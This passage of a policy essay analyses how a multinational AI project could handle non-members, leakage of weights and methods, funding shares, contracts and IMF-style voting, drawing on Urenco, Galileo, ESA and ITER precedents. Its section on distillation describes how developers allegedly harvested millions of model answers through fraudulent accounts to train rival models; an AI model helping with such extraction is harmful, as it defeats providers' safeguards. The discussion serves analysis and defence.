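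Those private benefits shrink if the project sells its AI to everyone at low prices, or if comparable open models appear a few months later, because members' access is then worth little extra. A ban on training outside the project, if it worked, would prevent new near-frontier open models, but non-members would still benefit from the added safety.

The project can tolerate some free riding on funding, because it needs money from only a few rich states. New Zealand's refusal to pay, for example, would hardly affect the budget. But the project needs restraint from every state that could train a dangerous model, because one rival training run could undo the safety that the others had paid for.

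The Forethought proposal rewards non-members for restraint without asking them to pay. Besides cheap access, trade and a promise to respect their sovereignty, states that stop frontier training would share a 10% block of equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, India, with some 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the project, and a country with a very small population would receive about 0.03%. The eight smaller founders would have to pay for their stakes, which would average 1.9% each. India could stay out and still own almost half as much as the average smaller founder, so it would have little reason to buy more unless it wanted votes.

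Many of these countries could never have trained a frontier model, so they would give up nothing. MacAskill defends the payment as fair, and also argues that states that benefit have less reason to steal the weights, spy on the project or cut corners on safety in a race. The second reason applies to few countries, since most could not race, so the block of equity looks more like a way to win acceptance than a payment for restraint.

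### Offer or coercion

A proposal is an offer if a state that refuses it is no worse off than before, and coercive if refusal brings a penalty. The equity and the cheap access are offers. The trade rule is coercive, because states that keep training frontier models would lose AI-related trade they now have. As more goods and services come to involve AI, the penalty could extend to much of their commerce. The promise to respect sovereignty is harder to count as an offer, because states already expect this of each other. Making it conditional suggests that the sovereignty of states that refuse might be violated.

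The penalty can make a state accept a bad deal. In the example with buying and joining, suppose the state's best alternative is its own programme, also worth 6, and exclusion from trade lowers that to 3. Joining is worth 9 − 6d, which stays above 3 until d reaches 100%. The state would join even if it thought the leader would almost certainly break its promises. Its signature would therefore be weak evidence that the terms were fair, and it would have good reason to keep a secret programme.

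MacAskill describes the rule as a way to enforce minimal safety standards. A penalty is easier to justify if a state's training runs endanger everyone, just as countries may object to a neighbour's unsafe reactor. But the project would do the largest training runs and eventually build superintelligence, so excluded states could reasonably ask who would be allowed to stop that work.

### China and the states that could not win alone

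Canada or Brazil could expect to gain almost nothing from racing the United States, so their realistic choices are to join the project, buy access to AI, or use open models. Such states may accept a small share and a weak vote if membership protects them better than a contract would. China is about half a year behind and could conceivably win, so it would also need compensation for giving up that chance.

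MacAskill's terms would require China to stop the frontier training that makes it worth recruiting, and would offer it little in return. As a non-founding member, China could buy some of the 23% of equity open to outsiders, but even the whole 23% would not give it a veto.

Exclusion from trade would also hurt China less than a smaller state, because China has its own models and a huge home market. Brookings reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 29 founding members, some of which might keep buying from China. A boycott by the project's members could therefore divide the world into two AI blocs that are still racing each other.

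Washington is already trying to reduce what China can achieve alone. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule also requires a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies remote access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s at a data centre anywhere in the world. In the bargaining model, this kind of pressure lowers the share that China would accept. But Washington has not paired the rule with an offer to join any project, so Beijing can respond only by finding other chips or making its own. According to Leicht, Washington was reluctant to restrict chip sales in the past partly because it feared this response.

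## How members learn from a shared project, and how leaks are limited

A lagging state that hopes to catch up wants its engineers to learn how the project builds AI. The leading state regards this learning as *leakage*, the spread of know-how to states or uses it did not intend. Engineers who have helped with a large training run can use that experience at home, and a treaty cannot remove what they have learned.

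In the bargaining model, a leader might tolerate little leakage. In the medium-gap case, suppose the leader's 78% share of the joint project is worth 70.2, compared with 68 from a race. The laggard might learn enough to leave and race on nearly equal terms, which would cut the leader's race value to 38.5. The leader should then join only if it thinks the chance of this is below 7%. If the project's rules instead keep most know-how from the laggard, so that joining raises its chance of winning a later race from 20% to only 25%, and the race is no more dangerous than before, the leader could accept a 34% chance that the laggard leaves. But the laggard would learn less, so it would want more money or votes in return.

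### What can leak

A project has several kinds of secret, and they spread at different speeds. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| What leaks | How fast it spreads | How long it stays useful | Whether anyone can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours | Months, until better models appear | No, but the holder needs chips to run them |
| Training methods | Days to months | Perhaps years, since they also improve later models | No |
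| Chip designs | Hours to copy, years to manufacture | Several years | No, but suppliers can withhold machines and parts |
| Staff experience | As fast as people change jobs | A few years, less if methods change quickly | No, but the project can stop people gaining more |

Weights are the easiest part of the project to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in just over two hours. China is about half a year behind, so stolen weights would save its developers about that much time, or more if the stolen model sped up their research. Encrypting the weights and splitting the keys among members would make a stolen file useless to anyone without the keys.

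Training methods are harder to guard because people can explain them in conversation. They are most valuable to a state with good researchers but few chips, since more efficient methods let it get the same results with less compute. China fits that description better than any other state.

A stolen chip design is little use without a factory that can make the chip, and China can't buy the EUV machines such a factory needs. Experience is the slowest to spread, because much of it is judgement that people gain from failed training runs and never write down. A lagging state can get it only by hiring people who have it or by sending its own engineers to work on the project.

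### Distillation

A project can also leak through distillation. A customer could collect many of its AI's answers and train a rival model on the best of them. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account on average. A busy legitimate customer could easily have that many. In the same month, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

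In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot used answers from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Kimi K3 was in the rankings by July, so if the allegation is true, distillation can spread abilities in less than two months.

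Some of the agencies' details can't be correct. They say DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two models, including R1, which came out in early 2025. But they list GPT-5 among the models it copied, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly notes that the American companies are also accused of training on other people's data without permission.

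Distillation narrows the capability gap by an uncertain amount. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company can't measure them precisely. He also says advanced chips still matter. A model's answers show what it can do but not how to build its successor, so distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

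A shared project would find it hard to prevent distillation while serving many countries. It could close suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations from third parties whose accounts are legitimate. Offering non-members cheap access, as MacAskill proposes, would create many more of these records. A ban on large training runs outside the project would help, but distillation reduces the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so the ban would have to set a lower compute limit.

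### Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Nuclear technology provides a precedent for theft from a multinational project. Urenco enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the company in 1971, as Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) recount in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*

According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo with his employers' consent, although he was not cleared to enter it. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate German designs for two advanced centrifuges,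 and he had unsupervised access to the designs for 16 days.

Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium 28 months later, in April 1978, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later supplied Iran and Libya, and probably North Korea. In early 2004, diplomats said centrifuge equipment in Libya clearly followed the designs of Urenco's Dutch and German partners, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

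Urenco's other members learned of the breach late. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), the British MP Tam Dalyell complained that people in the Netherlands had known about it for four years before they told Britain and West Germany. He argued that an earlier warning might have alerted British officials when Pakistan bought inverters, which control centrifuge motors, from a British supplier. The delay may have come from a failure to understand how serious the breach was. The British prime minister's reply in Hansard (1980) mentions a confidential Dutch report on how well officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities.

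Khan's theft is weaker evidence against multinational projects than it first appears, because Pakistan was not a member of Urenco and a purely Dutch programme could have employed the same careless subcontractor. But the partnership made the loss worse by bringing German designs to the Netherlands, where Khan could copy them.

Stolen model weights could do harm much sooner than the centrifuge blueprints Khan stole. He needed more than two years and many foreign parts to turn the blueprints into enriched uranium, which gave governments time to block exports. A thief with model weights and enough chips could run the model within days. But a model falls behind the frontier within months, while centrifuge designs remained useful for decades. Keeping weights secret for a year would therefore protect much of their competitive value, though an old model that can help someone build a biological weapon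 is still dangerous.

### China in Galileo

China's participation in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a closer precedent for a rival that joins, learns and leaves. China and the EU signed a cooperation agreement in October 2003, and China promised €200 million. A year later China joined the body managing the project, and from April 2005 three Chinese experts worked in the body's Brussels office, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*.

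The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) limited what China could learn. It left the encrypted service for governments, the system's security features and classified information to a separate agreement, and kept European export controls in force. Some American critics thought such limits would fail. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* argues that preventing the transfer of technology to China would be almost impossible.

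By 2007 Europe had shut China out of major decisions on Galileo, partly over security and partly because the plan to finance the project with private money had collapsed. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* quotes the representative of a Chinese state space company as saying "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". By 2009 China was making rapid progress on its own system, BeiDou-2, while Galileo was behind schedule. China also planned to broadcast on the frequencies that Europe wanted for its encrypted service.

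How much China learned from Galileo is disputed. A press investigation, *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe*, draws on interviews with European researchers and on diplomatic cables, and concludes that the know-how behind BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, came from the partnership. But the 2003 agreement already described China's satellite navigation work as advanced and mentioned BeiDou. China might have built a modern system without Europe, though perhaps later or at greater cost.

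Europe's refusal to give China full membership in Galileo also gave China a reason to continue alone. Dinerman argues in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* that China then had no good reason to accept a minor role. If an AI project admitted China and later restricted its access, it could likewise end up with a rival that had already learned something from the project and had less reason to stay. The members would do better to settle the limits on access before China joined.

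The comparison with AI has limits. Europe was behind the United States in satellite navigation, so it had less of a lead to lose than the United States has in AI. The two navigation systems could also operate side by side, despite the dispute over frequencies. But a member that left an AI monopoly to train its own frontier models would restart the race the project was meant to end.

### What protection costs a junior member

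The simplest way to limit leaks is to give some members less access than others. Forethought suggests that a few founders could have full access to the technology, while states that join later have limited access. The later members would pay for AI without learning how to build it. Unless they received a vote or a share of the profits, they would be little better off than customers.

National law can leave members with unequal access even where a treaty promises equal access. Intelsat's members had the right to use its inventions and technical data for free. But Intelsat struggled to get technical information from American military satellite systems because of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for defence technology. An AI project that relied on American military research could have the same trouble, and its other members would then receive less than they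 had paid for.

The project could also let members use the AI without holding its weights. A member could then run its hospitals or tax office on the project's best model, but whoever operated the data centres could cut it off, and the member couldn't examine the weights for hidden faults. Measures against distillation could also give honest members worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the project wrongly suspected a member's health ministry, the ministry might act on poor answers without knowing it. The project could avoid this by warning users it suspected, but a real distiller who was warned would know to open new accounts.

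Staff vetting keeps junior members from learning some of what they joined to learn. Researchers would need to pass security checks, and the rules might stop those who passed from discussing their work in their home country or joining a national AI company afterwards. A state could send its best people and gain little for years. Khan's visits to Almelo show that vetting also has to cover contractors, and that managers have to turn away people without clearance.

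Sealed facilities protect secrets even from the people who operate them. Urenco's technology now belongs to the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French company Areva jointly owned when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote. They call the enrichment plants "black boxes" because the operators can't see the centrifuge technology inside. The United States accepted such a plant in New Mexico, where only a few people at the nuclear regulator and Urenco's American subsidiary received some classified design information. A state that wants the product will therefore sometimes host foreign technology that it cannot inspect.

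An AI data centre could work in a similar way, with only the project's staff allowed inside. The host would gain jobs and the power to cut off the electricity, but it would learn little about training. The host would also need to confirm that the project was not using the centre against it, so inspectors would have to see part of what was inside.

Strict security can also put off investors. In 2013 the Netherlands wanted the founding governments to have the power to dismiss Urenco's directors and remove shareholders' voting rights. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, representatives of other shareholders and possible buyers warned that these powers would make a sale unattractive. A state buying into an AI project would pay less for shares if other governments could override its rights.

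Junior members might lose less from a delay in learning the project's methods than from a permanent ban. For example, the project could teach every member its training methods after twelve months. China would probably have found equivalents for many of them by then, while Canada would still learn a lot. This resembles the deal in Stafford and Trager's model in which the leader shares its older discoveries. A delay would not suit methods that were still dangerous after a year, and during an intelligence explosion year-old methods might be almost worthless.

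### Whether private companies keep secrets better

One objection to adding members is that each one raises the risk of a leak. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one serious leak that year would be about 17%. Adding a member would be worth it only if the money or chips it brought outweighed the extra risk.

Supporters can reply that private companies also leak. If four frontier companies each had a 5% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one would be about 19%, slightly higher than for the nine-member project. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how one project with many members could be as secure as several competing companies. The comparison is less favourable to the project if it hires those companies to do the work, as MacAskill proposes, because it would then have their weaknesses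 as well as those of its members.

The evidence for this reply is stronger for some secrets than for others. Leicht describes researchers carrying unpublished methods between American companies, which suggests that a shared project could protect methods as well as the companies do without being very secure. Distillation shows that companies also lose some of their models' abilities through ordinary sales. But the Chinese developers are accused of collecting the models' answers, not stealing their weights, so the distillation campaigns don't show that companies guard their weights badly. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan that gives many members copies of the weights than against one that shares methods.

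Membership could also make some leaks easier to stop. The American agencies want companies, the US government and allied countries to share information about distillation, because no single provider can easily detect a developer that spreads its requests over several. A treaty could require members to report suspected breaches within days, which might have helped Britain and West Germany in Khan's case. Governments would still be tempted to hide their failures. Dalyell suspected that people in the Netherlands had kept quiet out of political embarrassment, and a junior member would have even more reason to keep quiet if it could lose access to the project's AI by admitting a leak.

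## Who pays and who gets the contracts

A member that learns little from a shared project will want something else for its money, and contracts for its own firms are the return most visible to its voters. The founders therefore must decide how much each member pays and whether the project must spend some of that money in the member's country.

### By income, in components or by use

CERN charges its members according to national income. Its *Scale of contributions for 2011* averages each country's net national income over three years and converts it into Swiss francs. For 2026, CERN lists contributions of 1,232 million francs from 25 member states. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or about two million francs. This method suits small or poor countries with active scientists, because they pay no more if they use the accelerators more. It also lets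 members cover for a small payer in trouble, though they could not replace a large one so easily. When CERN waived Ukraine's 2026 contribution of about a million francs, the member states covered it in proportion to their own shares, which cost Germany roughly 200,000 francs.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, receives most of its contributions as finished components. The EU, as host, provides about 45% of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States provide about 9% each. Each member orders its components mainly from its own industry, so most of the money stays at home and domestic firms learn to make components that are difficult to build. The equal shares also favour the largest economies. The United States pays the same share as South Korea, whose economy is less than a tenth the size.

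Intelsat set each member's share by its use, which it first estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that the estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1%. Light users paid little, while heavy users paid more but also received more of the returns and more votes.

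These methods would split the cost of an AI project very differently. If the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal paid in proportion to national income, the United States would pay about 60% and the other eight about 40%. His plan gives those eight only 15% of the equity, so they would refuse this split unless they also received more shares.

Charging by use would cost the six G7 members other than the United States less, but how much less depends on how use is measured. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these six countries have about 7% of the group's AI chips, so they would together pay about 7% of the group's bill if use were measured by the chips on a country's territory. Measuring use by where customers live would raise their share, because American data centres also serve foreign customers. If votes followed payments, the United States might prefer to count chips, since it would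 pay more but also get more votes.

### Fair return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) promises its members that their firms will receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the members pay, a rule called *fair return* or geo-return. According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, the agency measures each country's return with an industrial return coefficient, which is the country's share of the weighted value of contracts divided by its share of contributions.

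Suppose a member pays 10% of the budget and the agency awards contracts with a total weighted value of €1 billion. The member's firms win €60 million of satellite software, which has a weight of 1, and €40 million of building work, which has a weight of 0.5. Their weighted total is €80 million, or 8% of the agency's total. Dividing this by the member's 10% share of the budget gives a coefficient of 0.8. The weights prevent the agency from meeting one country's share with construction contracts while giving all the electronics work to another.

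The ideal coefficient is 1. ESA calculates the figures every quarter and reviews them formally every five years. Its council of member states sets a minimum for the next period, which cannot be lower than 0.8. If a country seems likely to fall below the minimum, the director general must propose a remedy, which takes priority over the agency's ordinary contracting rules. In the example, a minimum of 0.98 would require ESA to take another €18 million of weighted contracts from firms elsewhere and give them to firms in the member state.

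European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 for every ESA member over five years. That figure probably compares the money each member received with the money it paid. It can't be the official coefficient, which compares a member's share of contracts with its share of payments and so must average 1 across the members, weighted by what they pay.

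CERN has a milder version of the rule. Its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a country as "poorly balanced" if its coefficient for supply contracts is below 1. In the year from March 2026, 18 of the 25 member states are poorly balanced, including Germany and Britain but not France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory. When a firm from a well-balanced country makes the lowest bid, CERN can let a bidder from a poorly balanced country match it. CERN still pays the lowest price bid for that contract, but firms may stop making low bids if rivals can match them.

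Fair return makes it easier for a minister to defend spending money abroad. If a government pays €100 million and its firms receive €92 million in contracts, the net payment abroad looks like €8 million. European Spaceflight considers this a significant incentive to contribute generously. In November 2025, ESA's members pledged a record €22.3 billion (ESA, 2025). Germany provided 23% of this, according to Josef Aschbacher's *Results of the ESA Ministerial Council Meeting 2025*. Canada's contribution rose about fourfold to €407.7 million, according to SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address*. Governments had other reasons to spend more on space that year, above all security, so the record is only weak evidence that fair return attracts money.

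### What the rule costs

ESA's fair-return rule often forces a firm leading a project to choose subcontractors from a particular country instead of the best ones. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that people in the industry often blame this for delays. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, also criticised the rule in his report on Europe's competitiveness, partly because of the delays to the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in 2024, about four years late. But technical problems and the pandemic also affected Ariane 6, and nobody has isolated the effect of fair return. Some critics also have an interest in ending the rule. De Selding's *ESA* describes France as both Europe's largest space power and a regular critic of the rule, and French firms would probably win more work in open competition.

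Dividing work can raise costs even when every supplier is competent. Suppose setting up a factory costs 40 and making all the parts a project needs costs another 60. If two countries each insist on a factory and make half the parts, the project pays 140 instead of 100. ITER accepted this kind of duplication. Europe and Japan both built production lines for its largest magnets, and six members made the superconducting cable for them.

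The parts also have to fit together. ITER's members divided the nine steel sectors of its reactor chamber between Europe and South Korea. In 2022 engineers reported that the edges of the first sectors were too far from the design to be welded as planned, and the sectors needed long repairs. A single national supplier could have made the same mistake, but ITER's central organisation has less power to make manufacturers correct their work because it does not employ them or hold most of the money. ITER's founders hoped to start the machine in 2016, and the 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034.

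Intelsat put price and quality ahead of nationality when awarding contracts. According to Forethought, its members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms were competitive on both. In the early years this favoured American firms, because Europe could not yet build a comparable system. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed the founding agreements. But the other members had the right to own and operate their own ground stations, so they could give that work to their own firms without complicating the satellites.

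ESA has been moving towards Intelsat's approach for some projects. In a competition for new European rockets, it planned to let firms form teams freely and then adjust governments' contributions to match the work their firms had won. A country whose firms won nothing would pay less. De Selding, in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, reports that some in the industry doubt whether governments will agree to effectively subsidise other countries' firms. The geo-return principle remains, although Aschbacher (2025) wrote in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that ESA would update its geo-return rules more generally.

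### What an AI project could divide

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, has the most detailed public budget for a shared AI project. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years and itemises €31.5 billion. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each of which combines several processors. Connecting them would cost €5 billion, and buildings and cooling €6.5 billion. A staff of 3,000, paid an average of €500,000 a year, would cost €4.5 billion. Energy would cost €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The energy figure looks too high, since the plan's assumptions about power use and prices imply about €0.9 billion.

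The Centre for Future Generations kept the same total in its 2025 plan and assigned about €25 billion of it to data centres. It notes that AI chips last four years on average, so members would soon have to pay for new ones. The total is also much smaller than Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years for a frontier developer, partly because Juijn and colleagues want Europe to explore neglected research methods instead of trying to beat American companies using the methods those companies already use.

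Little of this budget could be divided among members' firms in proportion to what each country paid. In a European project, €18 billion for chips and networking would go largely to Nvidia. Another €4.5 billion would pay staff, whom Juijn and colleagues want to keep mainly in one city because AI talent is scarce. That leaves €9 billion for buildings, energy and operations. A country that paid 10% of the budget, or €3.15 billion, would receive €0.9 billion of this work if it were divided in exact proportion to payments. More than 70% of the country's money would have gone elsewhere, but its ESA coefficient would still be 1 because ESA's formula counts only contracts within the member states.

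In an American-led project, Nvidia would be a firm from a member state. With the same budget, chips and networking would make up two-thirds of the €27 billion in non-staff spending. If the United States paid 60% of the bill, its coefficient would be about 1.1. Even if the other members won all the remaining contracts, their coefficient would be only 0.83, barely above the lowest minimum that ESA permits.

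These results depend on how the project decides whether a chip is American. ESA considers where a firm has its registered office, management and research, and where it does the work, so Nvidia would probably count as American. CERN considers where the goods were made or last substantially transformed. Under CERN's test, a server that a contractor assembled in Mexico with Taiwanese chips might not count as American. Washington could then claim that its firms were winning too little, even though an American company had received the largest order.

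The computing sites are just as hard to share. During training, chips have to exchange data at high speed, and long distances between them reduce efficiency. Juijn and colleagues therefore recommend between one and five campuses, with up to 40,000 superchips at each if there are five. At least 22 of the EU's 27 members would have no campus. Campuses and research offices would also suit different countries, because a campus needs land and reliable clean power, while researchers are easier to recruit to a large city with good transport links.

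Other parts of the work are easier to spread. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Part of the project | How far members could divide it | Who would have the best claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardly at all | The few countries whose firms design or make them |
| Data centres for training | One to five sites | Members with spare power and land |
| Data centres that run finished models | Most members could have one | Members with many users or strict privacy rules |
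| Training data | By language and subject | Members with good archives, health records or industrial data |
| Safety testing | Among several independent teams | Members with strong testing institutes |
| Applications | Very widely | Members with suitable industries or public services |

Duplication can be worth paying for in safety testing because two teams that test the same model may find different faults, whereas a second factory making the same magnet adds cost. But each additional team needs access to a model that the leader wants to protect, so security limits how much testing can be duplicated. Data centres that run finished models pose the same security problem unless the project seals them or keeps the most sensitive models out.

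An AI project could therefore copy Intelsat's division between satellites and ground stations. It would buy the best chips and build training sites in the best locations, and let members run local data centres and develop applications with their own firms. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would also give its research directors money to fund outside universities and companies, which could spread some of the work.

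Members that still received few contracts could instead receive a share of the project's revenue. Juijn and colleagues suggest a shareholder system that favours smaller countries but still rewards larger ones for investing more. Revenue is easier to divide than a data centre, but members would receive it only if the project earned money, whereas a construction contract pays even if the AI fails.

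The Centre for Future Generations suggests that countries hosting a computing site or the main research centre might also pay extra by financing their own infrastructure. If there were five equal campuses, each host would pay about €1.6 billion for the buildings and energy in the 2024 budget. A rich country might accept that in return for jobs and tax revenue. A poorer country with plenty of hydroelectric power might offer a better site but be unable to pay, so the members should choose the sites before they decide who finances them.

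### Paying with machines, electricity and people

Some countries' most useful contribution to an AI project would be in kind rather than in money. ITER, the international fusion project, values such contributions by agreement. Its members set a value for each component in advance, in a unit based on 1989 US dollars, and a member earns that credit when it delivers the component, whatever it spent. If the credit is 100, a country that makes the component for 70 gains 30 and one that spends 130 loses 30, so members have a reason to control their costs. But when engineers change the design, someone has to decide who pays for the extra work, and designs and prices change much faster in AI than in fusion.

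Lithography machines raise a different problem, because ASML, a private Dutch company, already sells them. If the project's chip suppliers pay the normal price, the Netherlands has contributed nothing. It would contribute if it paid for the machines, obtained a discount or gave the project's suppliers priority. A promise to sell only to members would also cost ASML sales, and accountants could estimate that loss.

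The Dutch government might ask for much more than that, since no other country can supply the machines. In the bargaining model's large-gap case, the leader would lose 12.4 without the Netherlands and the other suppliers, and they could claim part of that amount. Washington would point to ASML's price list instead. Accounting can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on whether the Netherlands would really refuse to supply the machines.

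Memory chips have several suppliers, so their market price is clearer, though it can change quickly. Suppose South Korea arranges for the project to buy chips at 60 each when other buyers are paying 100. South Korea's contribution is the discount of 40 per chip. If the market price falls to 50 a year later, the project will be paying 10 more per chip than other buyers under the same contract. Members could account for such changes by calculating the credit from the market price on the day of delivery.

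The time needed to connect a site to electricity may matter more than the electricity's price. Juijn and colleagues assume a price of €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, at which one of five equal campuses would use about €173 million of power in three years. A country that supplied it at €0.03 would save the project about €99 million. But the campus's chips and networking would cost €3.6 billion and, over a four-year life, lose about €75 million in value each month. A country that could connect the campus six months earlier would save the project about €450 million, so it should receive more credit for the early connection than for the cheap power.

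Researchers are hard to value because their skills differ so much. If a country lends the project 100 people whom it pays €80,000 a year, their salaries come to €8 million, but at the project's own average salary of €500,000 they would be worth €50 million. A government might also send people it could easily spare. The project could interview them and give credit only for those it would have hired, at the salary it would have paid them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes letting private firms contribute staff or data in exchange for part of the intellectual property. A firm that lends its engineers also learns from the project, and the valuation should account for that.

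The largest non-cash contribution would probably be the leader's models and methods. Suppose the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan provide $150 billion in cash, and the United States provides only American companies' technology. If the members value that technology at Leicht's figure of $500 billion, the eight would own 23% of the project. At a valuation of $1 trillion, they would own 13%. Much of the technology might be out of date within a year or two, but the shares would be permanent unless the members agreed to revise them.

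Who values the contributions could therefore matter as much as the formula. Competitive bids can set the price where there are several possible suppliers. For machines with a single maker, or for the leader's technology, the members would need an independent panel whose decisions no single government could overturn. If the United States had a majority on the panel, it could overvalue American models and undervalue Dutch machines, and so gain a larger share of the project without contributing more. The suppliers would do well to insist on fixing the method while they can still refuse to deliver their machines.

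## Voting by contribution and the example of the IMF

The members that pay the most for a shared project will usually expect the most say in running it. Under *contribution-weighted voting*, a member's votes depend on how much money or other resources it contributes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that struggle to pay what they owe abroad, has linked votes to payments since the 1940s. A lagging state can learn from the IMF's history how a member that grows quickly after joining fares under this kind of voting.

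### How an IMF quota works

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, which broadly reflects its place in the world economy. According to the IMF's Diriyah Guiding Principles (2026), the quota sets the sum a member must pay in, guides how much it may borrow, and fixes its share of newly issued special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. The quota also determines most of a member's votes. Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of *basic votes* as every other member.

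Basic votes greatly increase small members' share of the vote and slightly reduce that of large members. Andorra has 2,284 votes, of which about 1,459 are basic. The United States has the same number of basic votes in its total of 831,401 votes. Because of basic votes, the United States provides 17.4% of the quotas but casts 16.5% of the votes.

A formula from 2008 guides the size of quotas:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

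Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for local prices. Openness measures the country's cross-border payments, variability measures how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. A country with 10% of world GDP, 5% of openness, 4% of variability and 20% of reserves would score 5 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 1, or 8.1%.

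The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small countries. If one country scores twenty times as much as another, its calculated quota is only about seventeen times as large. The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The formula isn't binding, and actual quotas can differ greatly from its results. According to the IMF (2023), any change in quotas needs 85% of the total votes, and a member's quota can't change without its consent. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, so it can block any change alone. No other country can, since the next largest, Japan and China, have about 6% each. According to Boston University (2025), European countries can also block a change if they vote together. Changing the formula also needs 85% of the votes.

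### How slowly the shares change

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double its quotas to about SDR 477 billion and give emerging economies more votes. Key parts of the package needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015). The other members had to wait for the US Congress, which approved the package five years later. The package took effect in January 2016, and Brazil, China, India and Russia then all ranked among the ten largest members.

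IMF voting shares have barely changed since April 2017, when the United States had 16.53%, Japan 6.16% and China 6.09%, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). More recent figures are 16.50%, 6.14% and 6.08%. The next general review of quotas ended in 2020 with no increase. *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* attributes this to American opposition, and argues that the United States acted largely to stop China from gaining influence.

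In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, with the same proportional increase for every member. *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* (Tran, 2024) notes that this left the harder problem of changing relative shares unresolved. The governors expected the increase to take effect in November 2024. By April 2026 the United States had still not ratified it, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he supported a "strong, quota-based" IMF. The increase would take votes from no member, yet it was almost two years late when the IMF's committee of finance ministers again promised in October to speed it up (PressAfrik, *Dette, conflits et choc de prix*, 2026).

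China has the largest gap between economic weight and votes. Its share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), so it now has about a third of the votes that GDP alone would give it. Boston University calculates that strictly applying the current formula would raise China's share of the votes from 6.08% to 13.84% and cut the American share to 13.99%, which would end the American veto. It calls the cut to the American share a "non-starter" in negotiations. The poorest countries would also lose votes.

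The next review is due in 2028, and the members have agreed to avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. If "excessive" meant more than two percentage points, China would need four reviews, or about twenty years, to reach the share the formula gives it today.

### What a growing laggard should ask for

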